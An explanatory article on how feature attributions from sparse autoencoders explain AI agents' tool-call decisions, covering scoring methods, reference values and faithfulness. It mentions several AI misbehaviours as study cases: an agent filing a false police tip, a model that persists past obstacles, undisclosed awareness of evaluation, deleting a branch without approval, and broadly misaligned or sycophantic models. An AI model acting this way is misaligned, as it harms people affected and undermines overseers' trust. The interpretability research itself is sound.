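# Faithfulness of Feature Attributions as After-the-Fact Explanations of AI Agents' Decisions

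## What a feature attribution says about an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a search or submitting a form, and reading the result. Feature attribution is one way for engineers to find out why an agent did something they did not expect. It breaks the model's internal activity at the moment of the decision into parts called features and scores each one by how much it contributed to the action. The technique belongs to interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and engineers apply it after the agent has made its decision.

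In a case from July 2026, Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sending a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company sees "persistence" in most of its cases, meaning that the model works around an obstacle where it should stop. The term describes a pattern of behavior but doesn't explain what inside the model led it to send a form at the step where it could have left the page.

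### What the engineers have to go on

Engineers learn most of what they know about such an episode from the execution trace, the log of messages, tool calls, tool results and state changes. A tool is any external function that the model can call, such as a calculator or a web browser. The trace of a false tip would contain the text of the page, the words that the model typed into each field and the call that sent them. This is the best evidence of what happened, but it is rather poor evidence of why the model acted as it did.

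Many models also write out reasoning before they act, which can help explain their actions. But this reasoning is self-reported and can diverge from what drove the behaviour, as Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Features to Actions*. It can also leave things out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was under evaluation but did not write this down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so such omissions may grow.

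That leaves the model's internal state, which anyone with the model and the saved text of the run can record. Each record captures the state at a single moment, so it matters which moment the engineers ask about. A run is the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task, and each step consists of one decision and its result. Chaduvula and colleagues treat a run as a chain in which the agent at step $t$ is in state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$, which feeds into its state at the next step.

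A feature attribution addresses why an agent took action $a_t$ rather than another, given everything in its context at step $t$. The question "Why did the agent send the police a false tip?" is broader. It concerns the run, because the agent had opened the page and set itself a task some steps earlier.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. The context affects the model's next tool call only through these activations, but a person looking at one sees only numbers.

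Reading the numbers one at a time does not help much, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to the colour blue, academic citations and the word "the". The usual explanation is superposition, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes for models that control robots. A network represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each quantity is spread over several coordinates and shares each of them with many others.

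The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite activations in a more readable form. It learns many directions, called features, and describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A feature's weight in a particular activation is its coefficient, and a feature with a coefficient of zero is inactive. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, use an SAE with 32,768 features for a layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activations are 768 numbers long.

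The rewriting has two stages. Given an activation $x$, the encoder computes one coefficient per feature,

$$c(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ hold numbers learned in training and ReLU turns every negative value into zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its coefficient and adds up the results. The part of the activation that this sum fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error $e(x)$, so that

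$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i c_i(x)\,d_i + e(x),$$

with $b_{\text{dec}}$ a constant vector, the same for every activation. Take an activation of only two numbers, (2.3, 1.5), and three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and ignore the constant. If the encoder returns the coefficients 1, 0 and 2, the decoder produces (1, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.2, 1.6). The reconstruction error is (0.1, −0.1).

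Training minimizes the sum of two terms, the squared length of the error and the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Ahmed and colleagues explain why this should produce readable features. If a quantity is present in only a few activations, a single direction dedicated to it can reconstruct it wherever it appears while keeping both terms small. Training doesn't specify what the features mean, so a person or another language model reads the examples on which a feature is strongest and writes a short label, which can be wrong. The reconstruction error can also contain something the model was using, which no list of features will include.

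Because the feature terms and the error add up exactly to the activation, an engineer can remove one feature's term, leave the rest alone and let the model continue from the edited activation. Edits like this give meaning to an attribution, which is a score for how much a feature contributed to a chosen output, such as one tool call over another. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) treats the score as an estimate of how far the output would move if someone altered the feature in a specified way. The results usually form a ranked list. An entry might give a feature's number, its label, its coefficient at that step and a score of, say, +0.8 in favour of sending the form over leaving the page. The score may well change if the alternative is instead to ask the user first.

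### Active, predictive, causal

Suppose a feature labeled "numbers and numerical data" has a large coefficient just before an agent looks up a company's balance sheet. An engineer could write any of three things about it.

- The feature was active. This is a reading of one activation, and the encoder supplies it directly.
- The feature predicts the action. This is a statistical claim about many steps: the agent looks things up more often when the feature is active.
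- The feature caused the action. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Without the feature, and with everything else as it was, the agent would have been less likely to look anything up.

Evidence that a feature is active when an agent acts, or that it predicts the action, does not show that the action depends on the feature, though reports often treat these claims as interchangeable. For example, requests for financial data tend to contain numbers, so a feature that responds to numbers could be active at nearly every lookup while the model decides on some other basis, such as the word "latest". Conversely, a feature that is equally active at every step cannot predict which action the agent will take, but the action may still depend on it.

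The label in this example comes from *Beyond the Black Box*, in which Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on SAE features taken from two open models just before each step of recorded agent runs. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, in this case whether the step required a tool. The probes were right on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, and "numbers and numerical data" was among the top five features for GPT-OSS. This is evidence that the features predict whether the task required a tool, which does not always match whether the model used one. Tatsat and Shater then set the ten highest-ranked GPT-OSS features to zero, which flipped 4 of the probe's 10 test decisions. They did not rerun the agent's own choice of action with those features missing, and they say that a causal claim about it would need interventions while the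 model generates its output.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation inside the model and observe how the output changes. They can ablate a feature, by removing it or resetting it to a reference value, or steer with it, by adding to it. Numbers and the need for a lookup occur together in ordinary text, so observing more of that text can't separate their effects. An intervention changes the feature while the text stays the same.

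Guo and colleagues give a small example of how far the two kinds of evidence can differ. Gemma-2-9B, completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features for this kind of task with a statistical method that uses only activity on ordinary prompts. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked the example afterwards as an illustration, so it shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often.

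Readers can make the same mistake with feature labels, which normally describe what activates a feature rather than what the feature does. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined features with reliable descriptions of both, and for 70.7% of them the two descriptions did not match in meaning.

Experiments sometimes strongly support the causal claim. Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value while the robot model OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For twelve of fourteen kinds of motion, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved as the feature's name predicts from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Random features of equal magnitude did not steer the arm. This is strong evidence that those features can influence the arm's movement. It is weaker evidence about any particular past movement, because a feature's contribution depends on its value at the time,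 which may have been small.

Agreement among attribution methods is not a reliable substitute for interventions, because methods that share an approximation can make the same mistakes. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study of sentiment classification with GPT-2 Small, three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but poorly with the effects that the researchers measured by intervening.

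### Faithful and plausible explanations

Feature attributions are post-hoc explanations, computed after the agent acts, so they play no part in producing the action. The agent normally runs without an SAE. Engineers later run the saved context through the model again, record the activations, encode them with the SAE and compute the scores. Written reasoning can shape the action, even when it explains the action badly, because the model reads its own text while choosing what to do. An attribution has no such effect on the action, so its accuracy needs separate evidence.

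The standard terms for discussing that accuracy come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a separate text generator that learns to justify a model's decisions by imitating justifications that people wrote. It will learn to produce convincing justifications, but nothing in its training connects them to how the model decided. They worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation.

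Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not measure its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights would not explain the model's reasoning.

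This mistake would be easy to make in the Philadelphia case. Suppose the top entries in an attribution were labeled "police investigations" and "invented details". The page was about murder cases, so a feature for police investigations would probably have been active whatever the model did next. An engineer who found the list convincing would be responding to the labels. A feature attribution is faithful if intervening on a high-scoring feature changes the chosen output and intervening on a low-scoring feature does not.

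Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. An engineer with an attribution for an agent's action therefore has to settle whether the scores are faithful for this decision, what test would show it, and whether the result is good enough to serve as a record other engineers will act on. Scores can be faithful for the step that sent the form and still be of little use to someone who needs to know why the agent was filling it in.

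## Choosing the decision to explain and computing the scores

Before computing scores for an agent's action, an engineer has to choose the token at which the agent committed to the action, the alternative it passed over, a number that measures its preference between the two, and a reference value for each feature. Different choices can produce different but correct rankings of the same features, so a list of scores is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which choices were made.

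A toy example helps to keep the choices apart. Suppose a coding agent deletes a branch, which is a separate line of work in a code repository, when it could have asked the user first. Its preference for deleting is

$$F = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 2) - x_3,$$

and it deletes the branch if $F$ is positive and otherwise asks. The feature labeled "user asked for a cleanup" has the coefficient $x_1 = 2$, "branch looks stale" has $x_2 = 2$, and "deletion needs approval" has $x_3 = 0.5$. The two reasons for deleting add up only as far as a ceiling of 2, which either of them reaches alone. So $F = \min(4, 2) - 0.5 = 1.5$, and the agent deletes the branch. Every reference value is 0 to begin with. In a real model, $F$ stands for everything the network computes between the SAE's layer and the output.

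### The token and the alternative

A language model produces one token at a time, so one token in its output settles the action. That token is easy to find in models such as Qwen3-8B, an open model that starts every tool call with the same special marker. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, reduced the decision to call a tool to whether this marker is the model's most likely first token. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb, such as "write" a function and "discuss" a function, and kept only pairs in which the verb flipped the first token. They then copied the activation at the last position of a "write" prompt, at layer 24, into the matching "discuss" prompt. This restored the tool call on every held-out pair.

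Scoring the features at every position of the prompt can reveal effects that scoring only the last position would miss. In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, the verb's effect on the decision was located at the verb itself, and it reached the last position only in later layers. At the last position, the signal that controls the call stayed near zero through the first fifteen layers and rose sharply between layers 20 and 23. An engineer who has an SAE for layer 10 and scores only the last position would probably find very little.

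Gong and colleagues ran the model with its written reasoning turned off. When reasoning is on, the first token opens the reasoning, and the model may write that it will delete the branch before it reaches the call. Scores at the call marker could then mostly reflect the influence of that text. If the engineer wants to know where the preference for deleting came from, an earlier token in the reasoning is a better target.

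The first token is still informative in long agent runs, which are messier than matched coding prompts. Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between "write" and "discuss" activations into a single vector and applied it to recorded customer-service runs with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model had replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed 1.5% and 0.0% of these decisions, respectively.

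The marker is the wrong token for explaining which tool the agent called, since every tool call begins with it. The first token of the tool's name may be wrong too, because several tools can share it. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 tools, four of which had names starting with "get", including `get_weather` and `get_news`. They tried to switch the models from one tool to another by editing the last-layer activation just before the name. None of the eight main models switched between two "get" tools, because the edit could affect only the first token, which was the same for both. The same problem arose with real APIs. On a list of 15 from the ToolBench benchmark, the three APIs in each domain shared a first token, and steering between them failed on every sampled pair. To explain why an agent called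 `get_weather` and not `get_news`, an engineer has to use the first token where the names differ. The scores then explain the agent's choice only on the assumption that it was already going to call one of the "get" tools.

The choice of alternative also determines which features can receive a nonzero score. A feature that favours tool calls in general will count toward deleting the branch if the alternative is asking the user in plain text, but it will cancel out if the alternative is another tool call, such as listing the branches, because it raises both options equally. Neither comparison is more correct, but an engineer investigating a deletion without permission will usually want to compare it with the action the agent should have taken.

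### The number to explain

Just before it picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Token $t$ with logit $z_t$ has the probability

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when two options are compared:

$$\log P(\text{delete}) - \log P(\text{ask}) = z_{\text{delete}} - z_{\text{ask}}.$$

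The difference between two logits therefore equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities, and this difference is the usual choice for $F$. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study grammar, with "are" and "is" as the two options. If an action takes several tokens, the engineer can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each version and subtract one total from the other.

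Other numbers have drawbacks. A single logit can rise without the action becoming more likely, if the logits of the alternatives rise with it. A single log-probability hardly changes once the model is nearly certain. As *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out, going from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability, although it takes a large change in the logits. If an agent was almost certain to delete the branch, a feature that strongly promoted deletion could still get a log-probability score close to zero. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rises by about 9.2 between 99% and 99.9999%.

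Measuring plain probability instead of the logit difference can change which parts of the prompt look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where the last token of the sentence's subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. The paper also argues that probability can miss components that work against an answer. If the answer's probability is already close to zero, they can barely lower it.

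It also matters which model produces the number being explained. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed their scores for the output of a sentiment probe trained on GPT-2's features, then tested them against GPT-2's own preference between "wonderful" and "awful". The probe and GPT-2 may use different features, so some of the poor match they found could come from this substitution rather than from the scoring methods. Similarly, if an engineer trains a probe to predict an agent's deletions and attributes the probe's output, the scores explain the probe's prediction and may not explain the agent's decision.

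### The reference value

To measure how much a feature contributed, we compare its actual coefficient with a baseline, usually zero, its average over many prompts, or its value in a contrasting prompt. Guo and colleagues give separate scores for setting a feature to zero and to its average because these are different interventions.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend a contrasting prompt. They object to zero because it has no special meaning for most activations, and they find the average only slightly more principled. The objection to zero is weaker for an SAE feature, where zero means that the feature is inactive. Marks and colleagues use zero when they have no contrasting input. Using zero also gives every inactive feature a score of 0, which leaves only a short list of features to examine.

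A contrasting prompt lets the engineer vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the network deal with the landmark, while using those from an Italian translation shows where the network represents the language. For the branch, the engineer could edit the saved context so that the user never mentioned a cleanup, or so that the last commit was made yesterday. Each edit gives different reference values and answers a different question.

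Anything the two prompts share scores zero, however important it is to the decision. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the prompts included a template showing the format of a tool call. On neutrally worded requests, the model called a tool with an average probability of 0.85, and removing the template lowered this to less than one in a million. But features that respond to the template's text score zero, because the template appears in both the "write" and the "discuss" prompt and these features have the same values in both.

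A contrasting prompt can also give a high score to a feature that was inactive when the agent acted. Gong and colleagues scored the features of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what a component of the network writes into the activation. They multiplied each feature's average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt by how strongly it writes along the direction that controls the tool call. Over layers 20 to 23, features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the gap as those more active on "write" prompts, and the largest labeled group of these "discuss" features worked against calling a tool. Gong and colleagues conclude that the model tends to call a tool by default and that "discuss" suppresses this. Zeroing five suppressing features, out of 655,360 features in total, produced tool calls on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.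 If they are right, the model calls a tool on a "write" prompt largely because the suppressing features are inactive, and a list of active features would omit them.

In the toy example, changing the reference alone can remove a feature from the explanation. Suppose the contrasting context contains the same cleanup request but a fresh branch, so that the reference values are $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$. The request alone brings the first term to its maximum, so the staleness of the branch adds nothing and scores 0 under any method based on the output. Now suppose the engineer instead uses average values across many prompts as the reference, and the request and the staleness each average 1. The averages add up to 2, so the first term starts at its maximum and both features score 0. With a reference of zero, they can score 1 each, as the next part shows.

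Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same effect with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients, a method explained below, gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of ½ and ½ when the reference is (0, 0), and 0 and 1 when it is (1, 0). They stress that each result is valid relative to its reference, and conclude from a survey of 105 works that every attribution method makes assumptions.

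### Four ways to compute the scores

The engineer can compute the scores once $F$ and the reference values are fixed. In the table, $r_i$ is the reference value of feature $i$ and $d$ is the number of features. A forward pass runs the model on a text, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast $F$ changes with each activation.

| Method | Score of feature $i$ | Scores of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Cost |
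|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in activation | $x_i - r_i$ | 2, 2, 0.5 | One forward pass, or two with a contrasting prompt |
| Gradient times activation | $(x_i - r_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, with the gradient at $x$ | 0, 0, −0.5 | One backward pass more |
| Integrated gradients | $(x_i - r_i)$ times the average gradient between $r$ and $x$ | 1, 1, −0.5 | One backward pass for each point on the way |
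| Shapley values | Average change in $F$ when feature $i$ joins the others | 1, 1, −0.5 | Up to $2^d$ evaluations of $F$ |

**Difference in activation** ignores the output. It therefore can't show that "deletion needs approval" works against deletion, and gives this feature a score of 0.5, with the same sign as the other two scores. The method assumes that features which change a lot also matter a lot, and it is most useful as a first filter that takes little compute.

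**Gradient times activation** takes the output into account by multiplying the difference between a feature's actual and reference values by the gradient of $F$. Researchers often call it attribution patching because it approximates activation patching, which replaces an activation, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in $F$. Exact patching needs a separate run for every feature. The approximation treats $F$ as linear between the two values (a first-order Taylor expansion). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that computing all the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

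One backward pass is enough to score millions of features. Because the decoder only computes a weighted sum, the gradient with respect to a feature's coefficient is the dot product of the feature's direction $d_i$ with the gradient with respect to the whole activation. The engineer computes the activation gradient once and reuses it for each feature. The engineer can also score the reconstruction error the same way, as Marks and colleagues do, so that the total at least includes whatever the SAE failed to capture.

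For the branch, the gradients with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0. Their sum is 4, well above the ceiling of 2, so a slightly weaker cleanup request, for example, would make no difference. The gradient with respect to $x_3$ is −1, which gives a score of 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The scores add up to −0.5, yet $F$ is 1.5 higher than it would be with all three features at zero. An engineer who read the scores as a full account of the decision would see one reason against deleting and none in favour.

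**Integrated gradients** deals with this by looking at the gradient along the whole way from the reference to the actual values. The method comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which defines the score as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the reference to the actual values, the toy features are $2\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and $0.5\alpha$. The first two add up to $4\alpha$ and reach the ceiling at $\alpha = 0.5$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5, and the score of $x_1$ is 2 × 0.5 = 1. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 1. The gradient with respect to $x_3$ is −1 throughout, so its score stays at −0.5. The scores add up to 1.5, which equals the difference in $F$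 between the actual values and the reference. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

In practice, researchers average the gradient at a limited number of points. Marks and colleagues use 10, while *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites 20 to 300 as enough to come within 5% of the integral. Features in the same layer can share these computations, but features downstream of one another cannot. Attribution graphs, which map how features in successive layers affect each other, therefore require more computation.

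The name integrated gradients also covers a variant that moves one feature at a time and keeps the others at their actual values. With $x_2$ fixed at 2, the sum goes from 2 to 4 as $x_1$ rises. The gradient is 0 throughout, so $x_1$ scores 0, which differs from the score when the features move together. An engineer who reports integrated gradients should say whether the features moved together or one at a time.

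**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Write $v(S)$ for the value of $F$ when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The score is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in $F$ when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Whichever of the cleanup request and the staleness of the branch is added first raises $F$ by 2, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 1. "Deletion needs approval" lowers $F$ by 0.5 whenever it is added, so its score is −0.5.

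The exact calculation needs only eight evaluations of $F$ for three features, but Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible for more than about 20. Sampling random orders of the features gives an estimate instead. Explaining a simpler function can also make the exact calculation feasible. Xie and Al-Moubayed could compute exact Shapley values for every feature of their SAE because the function they explained was a linear probe. When the probe was a small neural network, they approximated the values for only 116 features.

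The scores also rest on an assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to set the feature to its reference value and leave the others unchanged, but this can create combinations that never occur in real text, such as a stale branch without any of the features that normally accompany one. The alternative is to average over real cases in which the remaining features have their observed values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent.

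### Why the scores disagree

For a linear function, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the last three methods give identical scores. If $F$ were $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$, they would all give 2, 2 and −0.5. Their scores differ for the branch because of the ceiling. One reason *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives for measuring differences from a reference is that they carry information even where the gradient is zero.

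Zero is the correct answer for both reasons if the question is "Would the agent have preferred deletion less without this reason?", because removing either one alone leaves $F$ at 1.5. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such cases as OR gates, where either cause is sufficient without the other. Integrated gradients and Shapley values instead divide among the features the change in $F$ from a situation with none of them to the actual one. A reader might wrongly conclude from the two zeros that the cleanup request was irrelevant, or from the two ones that $F$ would fall by 1 without it.

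The methods divide the change partly by convention, and the identical scores in the table result from the numbers chosen. If $x_1$ were 3, integrated gradients would give the two reasons scores of 1.2 and 0.8, in proportion to their size. Shapley values would still give them 1 each, because either one reaches the ceiling alone.

Attribution patching takes little compute, but it sometimes misestimates the effect of changing one component. How often this happens depends on the model and the layer. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Guo and colleagues compared it with steering in four models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its predictions closely matched the effects of small changes, but at five times a feature's largest observed activation, its error was more than half the predicted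 effect for most features. Explaining a past action usually requires changes within a feature's normal range, where the approximation was much more accurate.

Results are less reassuring for attention heads, which are larger components of the network. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. This error ranged from 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. They trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, meaning the gradient changes as the activation moves. A correction that estimates this curvature takes one more backward pass per component. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the error from 20% to 8% for identifying who received an object in a sentence,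 but only from 53% to 51% for recalling facts. Computing integrated gradients separately for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task at this model size.

A small number of exact measurements can also improve the approximate scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of many components tend to have the same sign on a single prompt. They measured a sample exactly, shifted all the unmeasured scores by the sample's median error, and used the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. These components were neurons, so the gain may differ for SAE features. With a zero reference, though,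 an engineer explaining one decision has few active features to consider and may be able to patch all the high-scoring ones exactly.

### Attribution in misaligned chat models

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether including the gradient improves on a plain difference in activation. In earlier work, their team compared a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning, listed the features whose activation differed most, and steered with each one to see whether the behaviour changed. Steering requires many sampled and graded answers per feature, so they could only test a short list, and a list based on activation might leave out the features that matter most.

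The new method needs only the model that misbehaves. Take a prompt, a completion $C$ that shows the unwanted behaviour, and the activation $a_t$ at token $t$ of the prompt in a middle layer. The score of feature $i$ at that token is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr),$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which falls as $C$ becomes more probable. This is gradient times activation with a mean reference. It is positive for a feature that is above its average and makes $C$ more likely. They typically use an SAE with about 2 million features, which rules out a separate run for each one.

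The formula uses the projection of the activation onto the feature's direction and leaves out the encoder, so a feature can get a score at a token where the encoder would have given it a coefficient of zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this simplification. They also warn that the approximation is decent only if the gradient is mostly constant between the actual and average values, and they suggest integrated gradients where it is not.

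To make the score specific to the behaviour, they sampled a second completion $C'$ that did not show the behaviour from the same prompt, and took the difference between the two completions' scores. Because the prompt is identical, its activations are too, and only the gradients differ. The result is therefore an attribution for the difference in log-probability between the two completions, the same kind of contrast as deleting the branch versus asking. They averaged it over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of completions.

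They did this for two models, using 35 pairs of completions for the first and 148 for the second. The first had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In each case, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and, for comparison, the 100 with the largest difference in activation between the misbehaving model and a separate aligned one.

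As a separate check, the researchers steered the models by suppressing each feature in the misbehaving model and strengthening it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both cases and both directions, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same feature ranked first in both attribution lists. Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature, although the text that activates it and the text the model produces when it is strengthened suggest somewhat different descriptions.

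This is good evidence that attribution finds better candidates for steering than activation does, but weaker evidence about any individual score, because the lists use averages over dozens of pairs, which reduce the noise from particular prompts. Steering has the same limit here as it had with the robot arm. The two lists also drew on different information, since the activation list came from two models and the attribution list from one.

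Dupre la Tour and Mossing used completions that the misbehaving model had sampled itself, and their reason also applies to agents. A gradient alone identifies features that could make a completion more likely if strengthened. Multiplying it by the activation restricts this to features that were also present, and so estimates what did cause the completion. This estimate only makes sense if the model produced the completion, because text from another model or a person involves no decision by this model to explain.

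Both case studies used chat completions rather than agent runs, so they involved no tool calls, tool results or earlier steps by the same agent. To adapt the method, an engineer could return to the saved context just before the agent deleted the branch and sample the next step many times. If the agent deletes the branch in some samples and asks the user in others, those samples form the pairs that the method needs. If the agent deletes it every time, the engineer has to write the alternative, and the score for that half of the pair then describes a step the model did not generate.

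## Why a feature that predicts an action need not cause it

Most of the scores in the previous section depend on how the output responds when a feature changes. In many analyses of SAE features, researchers use an easier method. They collect prompts on which a model did and did not behave in some way, then rank features by how closely their activity follows the behaviour, using correlations, differences in averages or probe weights. They present the top features as reasons for the behaviour, or steer with them to change it. Guo and colleagues object that this uses observational evidence to support claims about interventions.

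### Two models that agree on every prompt

Suppose an agent's requests for financial data always contain numbers and ask for current figures. The coefficient $x_1$ of a feature for numbers and the coefficient $x_2$ of a feature for current figures are equal at every recorded step. One model does a lookup when a request asks for current figures, so its preference for a lookup is $F = x_2$. Another does a lookup when a request contains numbers, so $F = x_1$. Both models have the same preference at every recorded step, and $x_1$ correlates perfectly with it in both. Raising $x_1$ by 1 while holding $x_2$ fixed raises $F$ by 1 in the second model but doesn't change it in the first.

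Many other models fit the same records. For any number $t$, the function

$$F_t = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

agrees with both of them, because $x_1 - x_2$ is zero at every recorded step. Raising $x_1$ by 1 changes $F_t$ by $t$, which could be large, zero or negative. The perfect correlation therefore tells the engineer neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. The differences between the activations of the observed prompts span a set of directions. We can learn from these prompts how the output responds to movement along those directions, but not along any others. So we can add a term to the model's response that is zero on every observed prompt and slopes as steeply as we like in an unobserved direction. Every correlation, rank test and probe weight stays the same, but the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in that direction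 can take any value. The proof assumes that nothing we know about the model in advance rules out such a term.

Collecting more varied prompts would only partly solve this problem. A single request that contains numbers but doesn't need current figures would separate the two models above, but an activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and covering them takes many prompts. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left groups of at most eleven prompts and therefore at most ten observed directions. In all four models they studied, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. Larger groups would lower this figure, which reflects the study's design rather than language in general. For agents, some gaps would remain however many steps were recorded. If the system prompt and the list of tools are identical at every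 step, the recorded steps can't show what either contributes.

An engineer who has the model's weights does not need to rely on such records, because one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, which is the missing slope.

### Where the error comes from

To measure the mismatch, Guo and colleagues turned observational evidence into a prediction. They fitted a linear probe that predicts the output from how far the activation points along a feature's direction, and multiplied its slope by the size of a planned edit. Call the result $\rho$. Let $\alpha$ be the first-order effect of the same edit, which is the edit times the gradient, averaged over prompts. The difference splits exactly into three terms:

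$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The term $s$, the Stein residual, arises when the response is curved. Suppose a feature $x$ is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the response is $F = x^3$. $F$ also rises from −1 to 1 between the two groups, so the probe's slope is 1. The local slope of $F$ is 3 at both values, so the probe predicts a third of the effect of a small change in $x$, and $s = 1 - 3 = -2$.

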